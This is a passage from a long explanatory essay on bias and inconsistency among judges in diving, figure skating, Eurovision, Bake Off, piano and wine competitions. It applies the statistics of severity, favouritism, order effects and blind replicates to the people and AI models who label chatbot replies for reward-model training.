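| 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.17 | −0.17 | −1.17 | +1.33 |

The first three dives give the judges' severities: +0.33, −0.67 and +0.33. Subtracting these from the discrepancies on dive 4 leaves −0.5, −0.5 and +1.0. C is therefore 1.5 points more generous than the others to this diver, which is exactly the favour we put in. C's figure of +1.0 understates the favour because C's mark also raised the panel average, making A and B look harsh. On a panel of seven, the figure would be too small by only a seventh of the favour.

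B stands out most in the raw marks but doesn't change the ranking, because B's harshness lowers every dive's average equally. C's favouritism puts dive 4 half a point above dive 2. An analyst who averaged C's discrepancies over all four dives would get +0.58 and might mistake C for a lenient judge. It is better to estimate a judge's severity from divers of other countries, or to estimate severity and favouritism together with a regression.

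The model measures only differences between judges. If C had marked dive 4 correctly and A and B had both taken 1.5 points off it, the table would look the same. But diving allows some outside checks. McGee, Downey and Berg (2023), in *Measuring Sources of Bias in Diving Competitions*, cite a study that measured splash height, entry angle and distance from the board on video. Trained judges' marks followed these measurements closely, and scoring from the video alone would have changed an important placing only once.

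### The judge accused of helping the winner

In the men's springboard event, Xiong Ni of China beat Fernando Platas of Mexico by 708.72 points to 708.42. Judges did not normally mark divers from their own country in a final, but semi-final dives also counted towards the total, and a Chinese judge, Facheng Wang, had marked three of Xiong's. Wang gave the first of these dives 8.5, while the panel's average was 7.86.

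Alliance for Decision Education's *How Olympic Judging Can Teach Us How to Examine Data* (2024) uses the case to show why a judge's wider record matters. Wang's average discrepancy was +0.17 for both Chinese divers and all divers. The article concludes that Wang was just a high scorer, although the figure for Chinese divers alone would suggest favouritism. The American judge, Steve McFarland, looks more partial, with +0.234 for American divers and +0.012 for everyone else. For the Mexican judge Jesús Mena, the gap between Mexican and other divers was 0.30 points, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.51.

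The lesson is sound, but it does not clear Wang. Osório (2020), in *Performance Evaluation*, lists every judge's marks for the disputed semi-final dives, including three by Platas and three by another Chinese diver, Xiao Hailiang. Wang's discrepancies on these nine dives were as follows.

| Diver | First dive | Second dive | Third dive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong Ni (China) | +0.64 | +0.29 | +0.07 | +0.33 |
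| Xiao Hailiang (China) | +0.57 | +0.29 | +0.36 | +0.40 |
| Fernando Platas (Mexico) | −0.57 | −0.36 | −0.07 | −0.33 |

A judge who was merely lenient would average about +0.17 in each row. Going by the spread of marks on these dives, chance alone moves an average of three discrepancies by about 0.2 points. The averages for the two Chinese divers are within or close to that range, but the average for Platas is half a point too low. Braeunig uses the term "competitor bias" for marking down a compatriot's rivals, and found only six studies of it. Comparing a judge's average for compatriots with the average for everyone can easily miss this bias, because a few low marks for one rival hardly change the overall average. But Platas's three dives attract attention only because he lost narrowly, and anyone who searches a large record for the most suspicious set of three dives will find one.

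Wang's marks affected the result. A dive's score was three times its difficulty rating times the average of the middle five marks. On a dive with a difficulty of 2.0, half a point from one counted judge was worth 0.6 points, twice the winning margin. If we delete Wang's marks from the six dives by Xiong and Platas and trim the remaining six marks in the same way, Platas gains between 1.9 and 2.7 points on Xiong and wins. The range reflects the difficulty ratings of semi-final dives, which ran from 1.5 to 2.1. Deleting any other judge's marks changes the gap by less. Wang's severity applied to both divers, so it cannot explain this, but ordinary disagreement could.

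Osório writes that Emerson and colleagues' results were not significant enough to support the charge that Wang had helped Xiong. In an earlier working paper, *Judgement and Ranking* (2016), Osório instead wrote that Emerson and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that Xiong had benefited. Both statements can be true if the test had too little data to decide.

The women's platform event provides the stronger case for a changed medal. Laura Wilkinson of the United States beat Li Na of China by 543.75 to 542.01. Emerson and colleagues estimated that Li Na would have won by 0.36 points without judging bias, though Osório notes that this was not necessarily national bias. The correction is 2.10 points over nine dives. Two to four half-point changes among the two divers' 90 counted marks would do the same, depending on the difficulty of the dives. Bias could therefore have decided the gold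 medal, but the estimate does not establish that it did.

### Giving suspicious marks less weight

Osório proposes a correction that organisers could apply before announcing a result, without naming a suspected bias. It compares each mark with two reference points. One is the panel average. The other is the mark that would fit the judge's habits, calculated as

expected mark = panel average × (judge's past average / past average of that judge's panels)

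The judge's deviation d_j is a weighted average of the distances from these two points. If a is the share given to habits, then

d_j = a · |mark − expected mark| + (1 − a) · |mark − panel average|

With n judges and D as the sum of all their squared deviations, judge j's weight in the final score is

w_j = (D − d_j²) / ((n − 1) · D)

In Osório's example, three judges give 7, 7 and 8. The first usually marks high and the third usually marks low, so their expected marks are 8.38, 7.33 and 6.29. With the parameter *a* set to one half, the judges' weights are 34%, 48% and 19%, and the weighted score is 7.19, compared with a plain average of 7.33. The third judge's 8 loses weight mainly because it is well above that judge's expected mark, which a trimmed mean would not take into account.

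The table applies several corrections to the two close contests. A positive number means that the actual winner stays ahead.

| Method | Xiong's lead over Platas | Wilkinson's lead over Li Na |
|---|---|---|
| Official score | +0.30 | +1.74 |
| Removing the estimated bias (2009) | – | −0.36 |
| Weighting by distance from the panel only (2016) | −0.22 | – |
| Weighting with a = 1/3 (2020) | +0.41 | +3.08 |
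| Weighting with a = 2/3 (2020) | +1.04 | +2.96 |

The winner of the men's event depends on the value of a, and Platas is ahead if it is below 0.12. In the women's event, the weighting nearly doubles Wilkinson's lead, while Emerson and colleagues' correction puts her behind. Osório concludes that the corrections are too small to clearly support changing the medals. The disagreement between the two methods shows how much the result depends on what the analyst counts as bias.

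The method has other weaknesses. Osório had no marks from before the Olympics and so estimated the judges' habits from the Sydney marks, including the disputed ones. A consistently strict judge loses some weight for being far from the panel, even when marking as usual. A judge can also lower a score by giving a higher mark. In an example from Osório's working paper, five judges give 8, 6, 7, 7 and 8, for a weighted score of 7.314. If the first judge gives 9 instead, the score drops to 7.303. Organisers would find that hard to explain to an athlete. Subtracting a judge's severity is simpler if they know which judge is severe.

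### Allowing for the choice of dive

The additive model treats each dive as a separate item. To compare the divers themselves, one also has to allow for the difficulty of the dives they chose. The many-facet Rasch model does this by putting divers, dives and judges on one scale:

log(P(higher mark) / P(lower mark)) = skill − difficulty − severity − step

The two marks are adjacent on the scale, such as 6.0 and 6.5, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of the higher mark rather than the lower. The last term is a separate constant for each step, since moving from 9.5 to 10 may be harder than moving from 6.0 to 6.5. Severity has a minus sign because here a larger value means a harsher judge.

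In *Dives.txt*, a guide to software for fitting the model, Linacre sets it up for a 1988 boys' competition in Illinois. Twelve divers each performed three dives of their own choosing before seven judges, so most combinations of diver and dive never occurred. Some marks are also missing. The model can still estimate all the terms as long as divers, dives and judges overlap enough. In the guide's rough starting values, a dive with an official difficulty of 1.4 has a value of −0.60 and one of 2.6 has a value of +0.99. Moving from the easier dive to the harder one therefore lowers the log-odds of the higher mark by 1.59, which divides the odds by about five. A judge harsher by 0.5 would divide them by 1.6.

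This basic model has no term for partiality, so favouritism appears as marks that fit badly. In a figure-skating study included in Braeunig's review, Looney used the model to find such marks, but could identify national bias only as a probable cause of some of them. To test for national bias, an analyst must add a term for judge and athlete sharing a country, as in the additive model.

The Rasch model is also closely related to the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models. Suppose a user approves a chatbot's reply with log-odds of quality minus severity. For two replies A and B judged independently by that user,

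P(approves only A) / P(approves only B) = e^(q_A − s) / e^(q_B − s) = e^(q_A − q_B)

The user's severity, s, cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry model. So pairing two ratings from the same user is as safe with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as with numerical scores.

### What simpler records leave out

McGee and Cao, in *Measuring Judge Agreement for a High School Diving Competition*, studied a regional meet with 25 divers, each performing 11 dives. All five judges coached competing teams, so favouritism was an obvious possibility. They fitted a model that estimates each judge's severity, ability to tell good dives from bad ones, and random error. Judge 1 was the strictest for both boys and girls. But the model doesn't account for whether a diver is on the judge's own team, so any favouritism ends up in the other terms.

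Two measures of agreement gave very different results at the same meet, and neither identifies a partial judge. In individual rounds, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.90 and 0.99, while Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.1 to 0.4. Kappa treats marks as unordered categories, so it counts marks of 5.0 and 5.5 as the same disagreement as marks of 2.0 and 9.0.

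McGee and colleagues had far more data, 39,105 high-school dives from 261 meets, but they had only the panels' combined marks and didn't know which team a judge came from. They compared each result with the diver's own average across meets. Scores fell slightly over the rounds of a meet, which they attribute to harsher judging, though tired divers could produce the same pattern. Without individual marks, nobody can tell a harsh judge from a partial one.

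Correcting for judges' severity changed the estimates of favouritism in the freeski study by Krumer and colleagues. Their regression has fixed effects for each run and for each judge in each season, so it accounts for a judge's severity even if it changes between seasons. In women's events before trimming, judges gave compatriots 0.58 points more than their colleagues gave for the same runs. With the correction, the estimated favouritism was 0.38 points, about a third less. In men's events after trimming, judges appeared to be 0.10 points harder on compatriots in the raw marks. The corrected estimate was 0.11 points in compatriots' favour, though this is not distinguishable from zero.

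### Raters need to share items

All these methods depend on judges marking the same performances. Suppose one group of judges marks only morning dives and another only afternoon dives. If the morning marks are a point higher, the dives may have been better or the judges more lenient. The model fits equally well either way, because adding a point to both the quality of every morning dive and the severity of every morning judge leaves all predicted marks unchanged. Having a few judges mark dives in both sessions solves the problem. Two judges don't need to mark any of the same dives if they are connected through a chain of judges, each of whom shares dives with the next.

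When each rater compares two replies, a rater's harshness cancels out, but their taste still affects the choice. Suppose a rater picks the list in 70 of 100 comparisons between a list and prose, and nobody else labels those pairs. The rater may like lists, or may have received prompts that suited lists. If a second rater labels the same 100 pairs and picks the list 50 times, the prompts cannot explain the difference between the two raters. The standard error of that 20-point gap is at most about 7 points if the raters err independently.

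Randomly assigning prompts to raters partly substitutes for having several raters label each pair, because a developer can then compare how often each rater picks responses with lists. But this works only for tastes the developer thinks to check. Finding unexpected ones requires seeing where raters disagree, which is impossible when each comparison has only one label.

The overlap need only add a small number of labels. A team of 20 raters with 10,000 comparisons could give 500 of them to three raters each, in changing combinations, and each of the rest to one rater. This adds 1,000 labels, or 10%, and gives each rater about 75 shared comparisons. An estimate from so few labels is uncertain, so the team should apply shrinkage before using it to correct anyone. The shared comparisons should be a random sample of the ordinary work, because raters who agree on easy questions may still differ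 on hard ones.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a developer has done this, because without reliable rater identifiers nobody can count how many comparisons any two raters share.

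## Order of appearance in skating and song contests, and order effects in labelling

The corrections used in diving treat each judge's severity as constant. If judges grow more generous as a competition goes on, later competitors gain an advantage. Comparing judges with each other won't reveal it, because the whole panel sees the same order. Researchers can detect this drift when the order is drawn at random. Strong competitors are then as likely to appear early as late, so without drift, the average score over many contests should be the same at every position.

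### Later skaters and singers score higher

*Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) showed that scores in the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating rose roughly in a straight line with order of appearance. CBS News' *Perform Last, Finish First?* gives the sample as 47 Eurovision contests from 1957 to 2003 and the European and World Figure Skating Championships from 1994 to 2000. In Eurovision, scores rose whether juries marked each song right after hearing it or waited until they had heard them all, which suggests that forgetting the early songs is not the cause. Juries that watched every act also favoured later ones, so the effect is not due only to phone voters who may have tuned in late.

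Dean, in *Important Eurovision research*, quotes a newspaper's figures, which give the last act a 13% chance of winning and the first act 6%. If these are simple shares of the 47 contests, they amount to about six wins for the last act and three for the first, a difference that chance could easily produce. The steady rise across all positions is better evidence of an order effect.

In skating, a draw sets the starting order for the first round, and skaters with better first-round scores start later in the second. Bruine de Bruin found that skaters drawn late in the first round scored higher in both rounds, and a 2006 repeat of the analysis with more data gave the same result. The starting rule may extend the advantage of a late draw into the second round, since a late draw raises the first score, which leads to another late start. She advised reversing the order in the second round. Courty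 found in *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* that skating judges rely on first-round scores when they mark the second round, although they are instructed not to, which could also extend the advantage. According to Discover's *And the last shall be first*, judges' favouritism towards skaters from their own country does not seem to explain the pattern.

Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, looked for the same effect in newer data. They used the Eurovision finals from 2009 to 2012, because from 2013 producers chose the order to make a better show. Among those 101 performances, later acts ranked higher with viewers (a correlation of 0.21) and perhaps with juries (0.14, not significant by the usual standard). The evidence was clearer at New Wave, an international contest for young pop singers where judges hold up a score after each song.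 Over 12 years, going last instead of first raised a singer's rank by 19% of the distance from bottom to top, or nearly three places in a round of about 16 singers. Order still explained only 3.5% of the variation in ranks, so it could change the result mainly when a contest was close.

### Contests where it helps to go first

In the technical challenge of *The Great British Bake Off*, a television contest for amateur bakers, everyone bakes the same recipe. The bakers put their dishes in randomly assigned places on a table, and the judges taste from one end to the other without knowing who made what. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025) analysed 14 seasons in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* and found that the judges favoured the first dish. A blog post on the study, *Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* (2025), puts the advantage at one place in a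 field of ten and a 14 to 15 percentage point better chance of finishing in the top half. From the second dish on, order made no detectable difference.

Reimão and colleagues found the same preference in other English-speaking versions of the show. They were wrong to guess that the last dish would benefit from being freshest in memory, and also wrong to guess that it would suffer because the judges were full. Stumm's *Sweetest of Studies* attributes the second guess to Rego.

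The blog post also covers a weekly Japanese comedy show in which ten acts performed in an order drawn by lot, and 100 audience members voted on each act straight after it performed. The first act's share of the vote was 9.3% higher than that of acts in the middle, and the last act's was 3.1% higher. So judges do not always favour late competitors, and neither expertise nor the timing of the marks predicts the direction of the order effect by itself.

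### Comparing with earlier items, or saving the extreme marks

Antipov and Pokryshevskaya describe one explanation, in which judges compare each act with those before it and give more weight to its distinctive features. In a strong field those features are mostly good, so later acts gain. Leaving out first performers, who might be a special case because no act precedes them, reduced the effect at New Wave only from 19% to 16%.

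In *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) propose instead a process called calibration, in which judges avoid extreme marks until they know the field. An examiner who gives the first student an A has no higher grade left if the next student is much better. Appearing early should therefore hurt good competitors and help bad ones. When students and professors graded filmed oral exams, a good exam earned an A in 11.5% of cases when it came fifth and never when it came first. A poor exam got an F in 30.6% of cases when it came fifth and 22.4% when it came first.

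That result fits both explanations, because a weak performance has mostly bad distinctive features, and comparison with earlier performances would make those features count more later in the order. Separating the explanations requires a performance with nothing before it. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, judges rated one gymnastics performance. Of the 21 who expected to rate only that performance, 12 chose "good" or "bad" over "average", compared with 5 of the 20 who expected a series. Comparison with earlier gymnasts cannot explain the difference because there were none. However, the groups were small, and the difference only just passes the usual test of significance.

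Comparison with the previous competitor also influences judges. Medical Xpress (2017) describes experiments in which a gymnast's mark moved towards the previous gymnast's mark if participants believed the two came from the same country, and away from it if they believed they came from different countries.

The largest test comes from Japan's biggest piano competition, where a computer draws the order and judges don't learn the performers' names. Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Does Order Distort Evaluation?*, analysed about 390,000 entries from 2004 to 2022. First performers scored 0.12 standard deviations below those who played eleventh or later. Most of the disadvantage fell on the first three, and playing last brought no benefit. Fatigue would not produce this pattern. Measurements of 106 judges' pulse and heart signals also showed no clear build-up of tiredness during the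 day, though these do not capture cognitive fatigue. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (2023) also found evidence against fatigue in legal decisions, which became more lenient over a sequence even when there were breaks.

Asakawa and colleagues favour calibration as the explanation, partly because performers who were alone in their class scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than those who played first of several, and were about 34 percentage points more likely to advance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study standardises scores within each class, which by itself would put a lone performer at the average, and because a rule that 35 to 45% of a class advances cannot work normally for a class of one.

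Calibration can also explain an advantage for the first competitor. In the comedy show, half the acts went through, so an unsure voter might approve an act by default. Because calibration can explain either an advantage or a disadvantage, it is hard to refute unless someone states the default in advance. It also explains little about the Bake Off, where the judges rank all the dishes at the end and have no extreme marks to save.

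Performers in live contests may try harder after watching their rivals, which could explain some of the order effect. *Good to Go First?* avoids this problem by studying written proposals to an innovation fund in Beijing, where early proposals were also at a disadvantage.

### What a random draw achieves

A random draw gives every competitor the same chance of a good position but does not reduce the error, as Bruine de Bruin points out. The singer who draws last at New Wave still gains nearly three places over the one who draws first, and next year's draw doesn't compensate anyone. Adding judges or trimming extreme marks doesn't help either, because every judge hears the songs in the same order and errs in the same direction.

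In 2023 Asakawa and colleagues gave judges at randomly chosen piano competitions a leaflet and a short video showing how much performing early had hurt contestants in the past. The warnings had no clear effect overall, although they may have halved the disadvantage in the advanced classes. More experienced judges were no less affected by performance order, and hearing a rehearsal performance first did not help.

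A more reliable remedy is to give different judges different orders. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya suggest this for Eurovision, where juries vote on a dress rehearsal and viewers vote on the live show. If the rehearsal ran in reverse order, the order errors in the two votes would partly cancel. A live contest can rarely vary the order more than this, but labelling software can easily shuffle the items separately for every rater.

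### Left and right on the screen

A rater who compares two chatbot replies usually sees them side by side, and may favour one side. Suppose 70% of raters truly prefer reply A, but 10% of labels go to the left-hand reply regardless. The other 90% follow the true preference, which gives A 63% of all labels. A's total rises to 73% if it is always on the left, but only to 68% if the sides are random, because it then gets half of the remaining 10%.

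| Position of A | Share of labels for A | A's lead in the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| No side bias | 70% | 0.85 |
| Random sides | 68% | 0.75 |
| Always left | 73% | 0.99 |
| Always right | 63% | 0.53 |

Randomising the sides leaves an error of two percentage points, which buying more labels won't remove. This error only pulls the result towards 50%, so it cannot change which reply wins. If the sides are fixed, the less popular reply can win. For example, if 52% of raters prefer A but it always appears on the right, A gets only 47% of the labels. This could happen if a developer always put a new model's replies on the same side.

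Assigning sides at random also makes the bias measurable. In the example, the left-hand reply wins 55% of the time, counting both arrangements, instead of 50%. Doubling the excess of 5 points gives the 10% of labels that ignored the content, which is enough to work back from 68% to the true 70%. About a thousand labels are enough to distinguish 55% from 50%. However, biases that cancel don't show up in the overall figure, such as when one rater favours the left and another the right.

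*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) estimates each rater's bias toward the left or right item. Its model adds a constant for each rater to the difference in strength between the two items, positive for a rater who favours the left. It assumes that most of these constants are zero, so it picks out the few raters who always choose one side or do so when tired or confused. The method needs items to be placed on the left or right at random, because if A were always on the left, a preference for the left would look the same as a preference for A. It also needs a record of who gave each label.

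The best available figures on order effects among people who label replies come from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Three to five raters compared the two replies in each task. Their combined verdict favoured the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with the rest undecided, so the second reply won 53% of decided tasks. The raters may have favoured what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Wang and colleagues cannot tell which, but swapping the replies' positions for half of the raters on each task would have settled it.

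Some developers add a copy of each comparison to the training data, with the order of the replies reversed and the label changed to match. Wang and colleagues did this for a model that takes both replies as input at once, which could otherwise learn to favour one position. The swap does not correct labels that raters chose because of a reply's position. An ordinary reward model scores each reply separately, without information about its position, so the only position bias that affects it is the raters'.

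AI raters are easier to check because researchers can show them every pair in both orders. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 such runs, many with old models such as GPT-3.5. In the median run, the order decided 40% of the items. Raters chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run, so a correction estimated for one AI rater may be wrong for another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is compatible with chance.

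### Drift during a working session

A comparison's position in the session is different from a reply's position on the screen. A rater may be stricter or less attentive in the first ten comparisons than in the last ten. A shift in strictness, like constant severity, cancels out when one person judges both replies, and a rater who only picks a winner has no extreme marks to hold back. The warm-up effect seen in piano judges should therefore matter mainly for numerical ratings and for answers such as "much better". Changes in attention and taste still affect a simple choice.

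A rater's attention can change a great deal during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people sorting small photographs into ten categories, a task with known right answers. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. These two people were selected because their accuracy drifted, so their results do not show how common the problem is.

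Without right answers, researchers have to look for indirect signs of order effects. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement between the raters fell most steeply in the late batches where long runs became more common. The raters may have been repeating labels without much thought, but a change in the texts could also lengthen the runs. Three equally common labels in random order give an average run of 1.5, and if one of them rises to 60%, the average is about 1.8.

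Hidden repeats give a more direct check. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked which uses of a rhetorical phrase in research papers they found annoying, and later saw 80 items again without being told. One kept the same label for 61 of them and the other for 67, and the changes showed no clear direction. The second rater's standard was steady within each batch, but the share of uses in recent papers that this rater marked annoying rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. Random order limited the harm because a stricter day affected all the groups of papers being compared in the same way.

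Preceding items and questions can also affect how raters label an item. A rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed less subjective. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that people called 40.0% of tweets offensive when questions about offensive language and hate speech appeared on the same screen, but 33.8% in one version that asked them in sequence. Shuffling items can remove context that raters need. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), raters agreed slightly more on the emotion in spoken sentences when they heard them in random order, but they lacked the conversation that gave each sentence its meaning. A labelling team can shuffle whole conversations and keep the turns within each one in order.

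None of these studies measured drift in people choosing between chatbot replies. Developers could look for it in their own records if each label has a time and a rater code.

### A shift that many raters share

Drift does the most harm when many raters drift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain makes raters favour instant reassurance, and they expect these raters to prefer replies that put off practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the comparisons, or from content moderation that the raters also do for the same vendor. Moderators' poor conditions are well documented, but the effect of those conditions on preference labels is still a hypothesis.

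Their statistical argument holds whatever causes the shift. If the usual chance of preferring the comforting reply is p₀, and strain changes it by δ in a fraction f of the labels, then the expected share is

p₀ + f · δ

The number of labels does not appear in this formula. In the example of a fifth of the labels and a 15-point change, f · δ is 3 percentage points and p₀ is 50%. With 100 independent labels, chance typically moves the observed share by 5 points, which hides the shift. With 10,000 labels, chance typically moves it by half a point, but the shift is still 3 points. Averaging removes errors that differ from rater to rater, but not an average error that differs from zero. For the same reason, adding judges to a panel that hears the same songs in the same order does not remove the order effect.

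Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who give one label each and work in groups of 200. If the labels within a group have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels are only as informative as about 48 independent ones. The typical error of the observed share then grows from 1.6 to about 7 points, while the shift stays at 3 points. New labels from the same raters would contain the same shift, so checking the reward model against them would not reveal it.

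The paper makes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for comforting replies grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires a developer's or vendor's records. The other four concern finished chatbots. For example, models whose raters worked under strain should offer more comfort relative to advice on distressing prompts, but not on neutral ones. However, a developer may have made its chatbot comforting on purpose. The proposed pilot would run 200 prompts through three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, mainly to check whether the measures of comfort are reliable. It cannot show what strain does to human raters, because GPT-4o supplied preferences for Tulu 3's training.

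Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest experiments that compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions, and note that these would need ethical review. A vendor whose work already includes distressing prompts could learn much without adding more. It could randomly assign raters to see those prompts early or late in the day, and give everyone the same harmless comparisons at midday. If strain changes raters' preferences within a day, the two groups should choose differently.

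## Wine judging: the same bottle tasted three times

Divers and skaters never repeat a performance exactly, so their scores can't show whether a judge would give the same performance the same mark twice. Wine show organizers can test this by pouring the same bottle again without telling the judges. A judge's severity and taste are the same for every glass, so any difference between one judge's scores for these blind replicates is inconsistency.

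*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) describes a test of judges' consistency at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each year, between 65 and 70 judges worked in panels of four. Each panel tasted a flight, or series, of 30 wines that included three samples from one bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

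Medal groups make some judges look less consistent than they are, because a change of one point can turn a silver into a gold. But a judge who gives the same wine a bronze and then a gold has changed its score by at least the full silver range.

The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Pucilowski (2019), who ran the State Fair's competition for 26 years, says in *Observations on Wine Judging* that faults are much easier to find than merits. If the same is true of people who rate chatbot replies, they will consistently reject nonsense but waver between two good replies.

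### What the wine accounts for

Hodgson also used an analysis of variance, which divides the spread of a panel's scores into parts due to the wines' quality and the judges' severity, taste and inconsistency. Inconsistency can't be separated from taste unless the judges taste the same wine more than once. Suppose two judges taste two wines three times each.

| Judge | Scores for wine P | Average | Scores for wine Q | Average |
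|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 86, 88 | 88 | 84, 82, 86 | 84 |
| B | 85, 81, 83 | 83 | 89, 87, 91 | 89 |

Judge A prefers wine P by 4 points and judge B prefers wine Q by 6, so they disagree by 10. Each judge's scores for one wine have a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error of the 10-point disagreement is 2.3. The judges therefore have different tastes. Their scores on the first pours also disagree by 10 points, but from those scores alone we couldn't tell whether either judge would have reversed the order on a second tasting.

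At the State Fair, only about half of the panels gave awards that depended solely on the quality of the wine, while in the rest the awards also depended on who was judging. The true share of unaffected panels may be even lower, because with only four judges the analysis can easily miss a real difference between them.

### What agreement between judges cannot show

A competition without replicates can measure how well its judges agree, but low agreement can come from differences in taste or from inconsistent scoring by individual judges. The first panel below uses the variances from the earlier ICC example, leaving out severity because it does not affect a correlation. The second panel has the same level of agreement for a different reason.

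| Panel | Variance of quality | Variance of taste | Variance of inconsistency | Correlation between two judges | Correlation between one judge's repeated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm tastes | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Unsteady judges | 100 | 25 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Both the wine's quality and the judge's taste contribute to the correlation between a judge's repeated scores, which is 150 / 175 in the first panel and 125 / 175 in the second. Having the same judge taste each wine twice halves the variance from inconsistency but doesn't reduce the variance from taste, so it helps the second panel more, where judges are less consistent.

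Ashton's 2012 review of experienced wine judges found a mean correlation of about 0.5 between a judge's own repeated scores. If this correlation is r, a judge's two scores for the same wine typically differ by √(1 − r) times as much as scores for two randomly chosen wines. At r = 0.5, they differ by 0.71 times as much.

Results from whole competitions look even less reliable. Hodgson (2009) compared 13 US competitions covering over 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 wines that had entered more than three competitions, 47% won a gold medal, and 84% of those winners received no award in at least one other competition. The 84% figure partly reflects how many shows the wines entered, because each additional show is another chance to win nothing. A good wine with a 30% chance of winning nothing at any one show would win nothing in at least one of three further shows 66% of the time.

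The better evidence is that winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another. If every competition gave gold to a random 15% of its entries, 48% of the wines that entered four competitions would win at least one gold, close to the 47% in the data. The organiser of one competition dismissed the findings as "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. But each competition has its own judges, so the results cannot separate inconsistent judging from differences in taste. Wineries also pay to enter and probably send wines they think can win, and a narrow range of quality lowers agreement even among good judges.

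The same ambiguity affects attempts to find bad judges by comparing them with their colleagues. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2020) compared 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines. Most judges' ratings correlated well with the others', but about 10% of judges gave ratings that looked random. *Wine Stars & Bars* (Bodington, 2025) argues that such judges should have no influence on the result. It also describes discussions after tastings in which one judge turned out to have prioritised how typical a wine was of its kind, another its quality, and another simply "I liked it". A judge with a steady but unusual standard could therefore look random too.

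Blind replicates would distinguish these judges, but Bodington reports that they are extremely rare within flights. Replicates need to be well disguised, because a judge who recognises a repeat can give the first score again from memory. UC Davis describes a study that hid duplicates in large flights. Three quarters of the tasters were winemakers, and they all knew that researchers were testing them but not which wines were the test. Judges who know they are being tested are probably at their most careful.

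### Rating and accrediting judges

Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, separate a judge's bias, discrimination and variation. These are the severity, ability to tell good from bad, and random error that McGee and Cao estimated for diving judges. A simple way to write this is

score = severity + discrimination × quality + error

where each judge has a different severity, discrimination and typical size of error. A judge who gives every wine 88 has no error at all and would pass any test of consistency. But this judge's discrimination is zero, so the scores are useless. Cao and Stokes suggest using the three measures to train judges and to help organisers select them.

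*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (Hodgson and Cao, 2014) proposes a formal test in which a judge must give similar awards to identical wines. The organisers can choose how many adjacent awards count as similar, and the paper gives the probability of passing by luck for each choice.

A judge's consistency has to be compared with what chance would produce. Suppose a judge picks at random among four outcomes, from no award to gold. The judge would give three samples of the same wine the same award 6% of the time and keep them within two adjacent awards 34% of the time. The judge would pass the easier test for four different wines in a row only 1.4% of the time, so a test needs several sets of replicates. The judge's usual mix of awards also matters. A judge who, without tasting, gave silver to 80% of wines and split the rest between bronze and gold would give three samples the same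 award 51% of the time.

When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to a major competition, few judges passed, and many who failed had vast professional experience. Hodgson and Cao therefore question whether experts can judge wine consistently at all. Pucilowski says that years of testing showed that judges were not very consistent, and that the State Fair dropped its qualification exam.

Accreditation also depends on judges staying consistent from one year to the next. Writing about Hodgson's work in the Wall Street Journal in 2009, Leonard Mlodinow reported that the most consistent judges of one year ranked near the middle in others, as one would expect if they had mostly been lucky. If about seven of 68 judges pass each year by chance, fewer than one of the seven should pass again the following year. A licence based on one year's results would then do little to improve the panel.

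Organisers could give inconsistent judges less weight instead of excluding them. Bodington cites a 1937 rule that weights each judge in inverse proportion to the variance of that judge's error. Suppose the error variance is 4 for judge A's scores and 16 for judge B's. The rule gives A 80% of the weight, and the weighted average has an error variance of 3.2, compared with 5 for the plain average.

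But replicates measure only the part of the error that changes between tastings. Suppose each judge also has a personal taste with a variance of 16. The plain average of the two now has an error variance of 13, while the weighted average has one of 14.1 because it relies mainly on one judge's taste. A consistent judge can make the same error at every tasting, so a panel that favours consistent judges needs some other way to check their accuracy.

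### Removing inconsistent raters from AI data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels record no preference, because people answer questions even when they have no settled opinion. They looked for signs of this in two public datasets.

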